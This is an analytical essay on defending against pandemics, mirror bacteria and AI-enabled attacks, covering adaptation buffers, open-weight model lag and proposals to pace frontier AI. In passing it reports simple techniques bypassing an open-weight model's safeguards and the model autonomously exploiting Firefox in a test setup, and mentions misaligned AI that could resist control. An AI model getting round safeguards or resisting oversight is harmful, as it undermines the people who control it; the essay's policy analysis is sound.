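In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For vaccines, that means an authorised product ready for initial manufacturing, so vaccinating the population would take longer. According to *From Product Availability to Population Protection*, which examines vaccine delivery in Sierra Leone, modellers estimate that meeting the goal for Covid-19 could have averted more than eight million deaths by the end of 2021. The estimated gains are much smaller without better manufacturing and distribution, and those who drew up the Mission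 accept that a "second 100 days" must follow to get the vaccine to people.

Vaccination can start much sooner if a vaccine candidate already exists. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* describes how Rwanda began vaccinating its health workers within ten days of declaring an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024. It could do this because the Sabin Vaccine Institute was able to supply over 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine. Researchers can prepare similar candidates for other virus families, but these help less against a deliberate attack, since an attacker may choose a pathogen that no candidate covers.

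The goal cannot yet be met for most threats. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, found that it was "not yet achievable in many areas". Several rich countries had cut their health and research budgets in 2025. The United States had closed a group of research centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, a programme for better Covid-19 vaccines. Many candidate products were stuck at an early stage, and treatments had lost the most funding. The Secretariat itself will close in March 2027, and nobody has yet settled who will track progress afterwards.

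Jimmy Rosen, head of the antiviral research organisation READDI, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem" in the announcement of the report, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*. He has an interest in saying so, but the Covid-19 timeline mostly supports his claim. The Secretariat expects AI to speed up the discovery and design of countermeasures, and design was already the quickest step.

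Slowing the disease is the other way to gain time. If the outbreak of 100 people doubled every three weeks instead of every week, about 2,700 people would be infected by day 100 instead of two million. By day 327, when Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine, the total would be about five million, and most of the world's population would still be uninfected.

### Defences that need no knowledge of the pathogen

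A filter traps particles whether or not anybody has identified them. People can therefore install filters, ultraviolet lamps and masks before an attack, and they can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage before anyone falls ill. The evidence on how well this works is uneven:

| Defence | Among the best measured effects | Rough cost | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation with air filters | 48% fewer Covid-19 cases in schools | A few hundred dollars for a portable room filter | Standard in parts of hospitals, patchy elsewhere |
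| Far-ultraviolet light | 98.4% fewer live bacteria in the air of a test room | Several hundred dollars or more per lamp | Trials and a few early adopters |
| Masks | 11% fewer confirmed symptomatic infections in villages given surgical masks | Cents for a surgical mask, about a dollar for an N95 | Uncommon outside health care |
| Wastewater monitoring | Often shows a known virus rising days before hospitals see it | About $125 million a year for the US national system | Over 1,000 US sites, mostly testing for known pathogens |

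The figure for schools comes from Gettings and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who compared 169 primary schools in Georgia in late 2020. Schools that both brought in more outside air and filtered it had 48 percent fewer cases than schools that had made no improvements. But the study was not randomized, and the schools that improved their air may have been more careful in other ways too.

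Far-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five lamps in a room-sized chamber where ventilation already replaced the air three times an hour. The lamps removed live bacteria as fast as another 184 air changes an hour would have done, which left about one bacterium in 62:

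share remaining = 3 / (3 + 184) ≈ 1.6%

Ultraviolet light has had much smaller effects in ordinary buildings. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. In their main analysis, there were 9 percent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a secondary analysis, there were 12 percent fewer. Residents could still infect one another in places without a unit.

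Masks also do better in the laboratory than in everyday use. An N95 mask has to filter out at least 95 percent of test particles, but it protects only people who wear it properly. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Abaluck and colleagues raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent. The 11 percent reduction in the table comes from the villages that received surgical masks, where most people still did not wear one.

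Vitalik Buterin assumes that better air would cut transmission fourfold. This is physically plausible, since the lamps did far more than that inside a test room. But even if treatment stopped nearly all transmission in a room, a fourfold cut overall would require treating the rooms where about three quarters of all transmission happens. Those would include many homes as well as schools and offices, and even a very good lamp does little when two people talk face to face. The measured cuts in infections are much smaller, at 1.9-fold in the Georgia result and 1.14-fold in the better of the two care-home results. Replacing Buterin's fourfold figure with 1.9 reduces his combined cut from 18-fold to less than ninefold, and each measles case would still infect between 1.4 and 2.1 others.

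Trials in single buildings probably understate what installing lamps everywhere would achieve. A child whose classroom has lamps can still catch a disease from a parent who works in an office without them. Small reductions also compound with each round of infection. If lamps everywhere prevented 12 percent of transmission, the tenth round would be 72 percent smaller than it would be without them, because 0.88¹⁰ is about 0.28.

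Standard sewage monitoring can't find a new virus because it tests only for known genetic sequences. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can, but only a tiny share of that material comes from any single virus. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus when 1 percent of people were infected, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find about 100 from the virus. Detecting it at 0.1 percent would take ten times as much sequencing and, if cases doubled weekly, would give 23 more days of warning. Nobody has yet paid for sequencing on this scale everywhere. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the CDC's ordinary wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

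These defences are the best reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose argument about delay concerns cures that researchers start developing once the pathogen exists. A lamp already in the ceiling has no such delay. Protection also doesn't require a cure. Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, when doctors still had no cure for it. But the defences only help if people install them beforehand, and by December 2026 most buildings didn't have them. For now, then, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that attackers have the advantage, even though much of it comes from defenders' choices and could be removed.

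### How much AI adds to the risk

Attackers also face physical limits. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that even a superintelligence needs supplies that take time to obtain, which gives people a chance to stop it. He worries more about the number of humans who could start a pandemic. If 3,000 people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 such people, that falls to 23 years. His inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows why it matters so much whether AI gives many more people this ability.

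The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about this, along with 22 superforecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published the results. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

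| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

In the last row's scenario, AI companies keep their most advanced models' parameters private and protect the models against users who try to bypass their restrictions. Major economies also legally require firms that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

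Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold.

A laboratory trial then gave a reason to doubt that step. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, whom *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes as undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Half were given access to AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed, and everyone could use the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. The difference is about one person, four compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it contradicts the large one that forecasters had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well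 Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters' median prediction was 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate.

The result lowered forecasts of an outbreak only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered both before and after, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. It does show that a model can do very well on a written test and still not make up for a beginner's lack of practice.

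Neither safeguard in the survey is fully in place. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American rules on DNA orders cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so an attacker can look for a careless one. Capable open-weight models are also already available.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made some of the parts, partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs.

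On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any attempt to create a mirror bacterium and published a 299-page technical report to support their case. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves. They wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium "causing pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how the warning came about.

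They fear that immune systems would struggle to detect and break down mirror bacteria. The molecules that do this work fit the molecular shapes found in ordinary bacteria, much as a right-handed glove fits a right hand, and many of them would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty, so mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

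Treating individual patients might be possible, because some antibiotics have no handedness and chemists could in principle make mirror versions of others. But doctors would have to keep treating people who remained exposed, and nobody could treat every wild animal and plant. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that mirror bacteria might outstrip society's ability to develop and deploy countermeasures at scale. Buterin's defences would help a little, because filters catch bacteria by size and would catch mirror ones too. This would protect people indoors but not crops.

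*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), argues that prevention has to come first because the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment and defence become impossible, and there may be few reliable warning signs before it. The study recommends that the United States commit publicly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of trying, and work with China on shared restraint. It supports continued work on countermeasures only within limits, partly because that work could require the same mirror molecules that would bring a mirror organism closer.

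Since the warning, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias, and the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it notes that stopping all such dangerous research would require further legislation. It also does not cover most purely computational work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had proposed a similar sequence, starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by stronger government action.

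It is uncertain how soon scientists could create mirror life. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, another RAND paper, that it might be possible in the next 10 to 30 years. A co-author of the original warning thought that a well-funded effort could succeed within a decade. But Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature and might also block the development of useful drugs.

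Both sides can be right, because a ban on making mirror organisms need not cover every mirror molecule. It is harder to decide where research should stop between mirror molecules and a mirror organism. Biologists faced a similar choice over recombinant DNA before Asilomar, but they could start with cautious experiments and relax the rules as they learned. If the first mirror bacterium could not be contained, nobody could safely make one to test whether the fears were exaggerated.

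## When protective systems would have to be ready

Protection is in time if people finish installing it before the danger reaches those who would use it to do harm. Setting the window of vulnerability to zero therefore gives a deadline:

latest start of installation = date the danger first appears + diffusion lag − installation time

Suppose a danger will first appear in January 2028 and take six months to spread, and the defence takes two years to install. To finish by the time the danger has spread, installation has to start by July 2026, a year and a half before anyone can see the danger. The tool also has to exist by then.

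Some proposals for meeting such deadlines would build the protective tool sooner or start installing it earlier. Others would keep the dangerous capability from spreading or delay its first appearance. Which approach is most valuable depends largely on how long the diffusion lag is.

### The buffer in late 2026

Helen Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer, because people can use it to prepare. She argues that controlling the most advanced AI is much easier than controlling a particular ability. The most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, which only a few companies have, but an ability such as helping a novice attack a power grid needs less computing power every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since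 ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She concludes that trying to restrict a dangerous ability forever would be oppressive and ineffective.

A temporary delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more attention to adaptation, to complement restrictions on AI itself, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. By that definition, a country whose computers update automatically is more resilient than one that has only patched a long list of known flaws.

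Open-weight models give a rough measure of when the buffer ends, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights were released. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

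The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, performs about as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

All these figures start from the public release of the leading model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Such a private lead gives defenders outside the company more time only if the company tells them what it has found.

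High costs can extend the buffer against attackers without much money. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the cost of attacks fell at the same rate, one that needs $1 million of computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and $455 in three. A government or a rich criminal group could afford the attack now, while an amateur would have to wait years.

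### A patch and an air system

Whether a buffer of two to seven months is long enough depends on the task. In the worst cases, US federal agencies have three days to install a patch. An ordinary organisation takes about three months to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting. Developers may first need two weeks to write the patch, which brings the total to about 104 days, or three and a half months.

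Air systems take longer. Suppose it takes a year to design, order and fit one for a large building, and a country's workers can upgrade a tenth of its buildings each year. Vitalik Buterin's fourfold cut in transmission would require treating the places where about three quarters of infections happen. If infections are spread evenly across buildings, treating that share would take seven and a half years.

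The table shows the latest time to start each job, counted from the day the danger first appears in a leading laboratory's public model:

| Job | Time needed | If the lag is 64 days | If it is 120 days | If it is 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an emergency patch | 3 days | 61 days after | 117 days after | 207 days after |
| Writing a patch and installing it at the usual pace | 104 days | 40 days before | 16 days after | 106 days after |
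| Air system for one large building | 1 year | 301 days before | 245 days before | 155 days before |
| Air systems for three quarters of a country's buildings | 7.5 years | 7.3 years before | 7.2 years before | 6.9 years before |

A few months of extra lag can decide whether ordinary organisations patch their software in time, but makes almost no difference to a country's air systems, where work has to begin about seven years before the danger appears. Restricting access to AI therefore protects software much better than it protects buildings. For buildings, people have to start early or find something quicker to install. Portable filters work as soon as they are plugged in, so the main limit would be how fast factories could make them.

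The buffer is less useful for software than the table suggests, because air cleaning can start early but nobody can patch a flaw before finding it. Once a capable hacking model is available to everyone, there is no buffer for flaws found afterwards.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 work out attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Working without human help in an isolated test environment, the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by building web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It failed against Chrome, though the researchers think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

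For such a flaw, the window lasts from the publication of the fix until the user installs it. Restricting future AI models cannot shorten it, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Developers can shorten it by sending out updates faster, or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready. They can also avoid it by removing flaws before they release a program, which is why Buterin emphasizes provably correct code so strongly.

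### Building the tool sooner

Bostrom's differential technological development aimed to have protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, and he was willing to use force to achieve this. Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed a gentler version called "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure hardware and tools for checking information. By this standard Drexler's active shield would be a bad defence, since a single leading power would control it.

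Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that a small speed-up could be enough to make a remedy arrive before a danger instead of after it. They doubt that anyone can bring a valuable AI application forward by decades, because companies would build it soon after it became possible. But they think tools that few customers would pay for could be brought forward by many months or even years. If AI capability doubled every four months, a tool that arrived three months late would face systems about 1.7 times as capable as the ones it was meant for.

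The proposed tools include AI systems for forecasting, for negotiating agreements and verifying compliance, and for automating safety research. To get them sooner, people could collect training data and write tests before AI is good enough for these tasks, so that developers can use the next general model as soon as it arrives. They could also persuade whoever controls the chips to reserve some for this work. The suggestion about tests looks especially good given the 2026 experiments on automated alignment research, in which AI did well when it could score its results and poorly when it could not.

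People can build protective tools without their rivals' agreement, which is often needed to delay dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on protective tools. They also thought some of these tools could be dangerous, because software that helps people coordinate could help a small group take and keep power, and software that makes commitments binding could make threats more credible.

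Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal is most useful where the tool doesn't exist yet, as with methods for controlling superhuman AI. It helps much less where most of the delay comes after invention, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. They partly account for this, since they also want people to improve interfaces, build trusted brands and prepare institutions to adopt the tools quickly.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises the more basic objection that defence has to work in every dangerous domain, because an attacker or a hostile AI needs only one where it fails. If there were five such domains and defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of success in each, they would succeed in all five only 59 percent of the time.

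That objection rules out d/acc as a complete plan, but d/acc can still be part of one. Browsers and hospitals are worth defending even if prevention is the only good protection against mirror bacteria, as it may be. But somebody has to identify the domains where defence is hopeless and prevent the danger from arising there.

### Giving defenders a head start

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a new capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier. She counts trials that measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons as forecasting. She thought the warning from AI companies' own tests about novices making known pathogens was already clear enough to begin work on protection.

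Anthropic delayed wide access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic and were assessing a competitor's model, but Epoch's figures broadly agree with them. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, just below Mythos Preview's 165.

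So defenders had a head start of about five months. They used it mostly to find flaws, and by November open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

Since November, Anthropic has offered the same underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. The public gets most of the benefits immediately, and the company restricts only the dangerous uses. This arrangement works as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model's parameters.

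A developer of open-weight models can't check who is using them, so Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the missing material. The measure probably hinders unskilled attackers for a while, and skilled ones much less.

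The main drawback of restricted access is that it concentrates power. A company decides who counts as a defender, and large firms with security departments are more likely to qualify than a clinic running free software for patient records. Whoever holds the only strong hacking model could also use it to attack. A few months of priority gives defenders a modest advantage, but restricting access for years would look more like a monopoly.

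Governments would need extensive powers to make restrictions on AI last. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation has been at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. A restriction is easier to justify if it has an end date and its supporters can say what protections people will install in the meantime.

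### Slowing the most advanced AI

A head start for defenders doesn't help against a misaligned system, which can do damage inside the laboratory that built it. Developers must either have working methods of control beforehand or delay the system until they do.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would take time to put in place too, just as the treaty chips in the AI Futures Project's story take nearly a year to make. Buterin proposed in early 2025 that large AI computers should need regular approval from international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

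In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI development but opposes a general pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes that people can build AI safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, for example by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors.

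The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the wait as a ban on using the model to make future frontier models more capable. Developers could still use it to look for software flaws or work on safety, so a wait could change the order in which safeguards and dangerous capabilities arrive, as well as the pace.

Such a wait matters most when progress is fastest. If a laboratory needs 90 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after, four models take about 169 days. With a 75-day wait before each of the last three, they take 394 days, more than twice as long. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would lengthen the same sequence to 211 days. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on laboratories to keep up with competitors, and reports that Amodei may lengthen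 it over time.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this let the company move staff to security and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is more than 400 a day, though the figure doesn't show how serious the issues were. The volunteers who maintain open-source software have far fewer resources, so a six-week delay would help them much less.

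It is hard to know when to slow down. If developers pause too early, AI can't yet do much of the safety research, and voters and investors may lose patience before the dangerous period begins. If they pause too late, the capability may already have spread, or the system may be able to resist. Carlsmith would save a pause for the period in between, but nobody can be sure of recognising it. Developers could instead wait briefly after every model, which avoids having to pick one moment but adds a smaller delay each time.

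Another solution is to make the delay depend on whether safeguards are ready. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued on 30 November that laboratories should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Unlike a 90-day wait, which ends whether or not the safeguards work, this requirement would last until a laboratory had proved that they do. But somebody has to judge the proof, and a company with a product to release is badly placed to do so.

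Slowing only the leaders also does less to prevent misuse than it seems to. If they slow down by three months and open-weight developers don't, the danger appears three months later but still reaches everyone on the same date as before. The delay helps only to the extent that followers depend on copying the leaders or obey the same rules. Amodei accepts that universal compliance requires a law. He also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

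David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because it would impose costs that large laboratories can absorb and startups can't. He adds that it "does not work at all" for the many small models that businesses customise. This is a strong objection to rules that cover every model. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a startup. The objection is weaker against a waiting period, which would not affect a firm that adapts a small model to process invoices.

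Still, falling costs make it hard to exempt small developers permanently. If the law defines a frontier model by what it costs to train, models as dangerous as the ones it first covered will eventually cost too little to be covered. If it uses a fixed level of capability, small companies will eventually build models that reach that level and lose their exemption. Legislators would have to keep revising the definition, and large companies would have the motive and the resources to lobby over each revision.

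There is no such law to revise yet. The laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### What to do first

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that the software industry had long fought attackers to a draw, accepting that some flaws would remain and trying to make them expensive to exploit. After using AI to fix many such flaws, Mozilla now believes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

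Anyone who shares this confidence, and extends it to other dangers, should spend first on installing defences. If the inventions will come anyway, another tool for finding flaws adds little. Money would do more good paying maintainers to repair software, replacing devices that no longer get updates, and putting air cleaning into schools and hospitals. Air cleaning is the most urgent because it takes the longest to install, at seven years.

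Somebody who rejects co-development should first make it possible to slow or stop development. That means finding ways to verify an agreement, building hardware that can enforce it, and passing laws that let governments use both. Where the first failure could be irreversible, as with mirror life, it also means banning the dangerous work before anyone can do it. Waiting for clear proof of danger would make these measures too late. If special chips take a year to make and a takeoff lasts 18 months, a government that orders them six months into the takeoff won't receive them until it is over.
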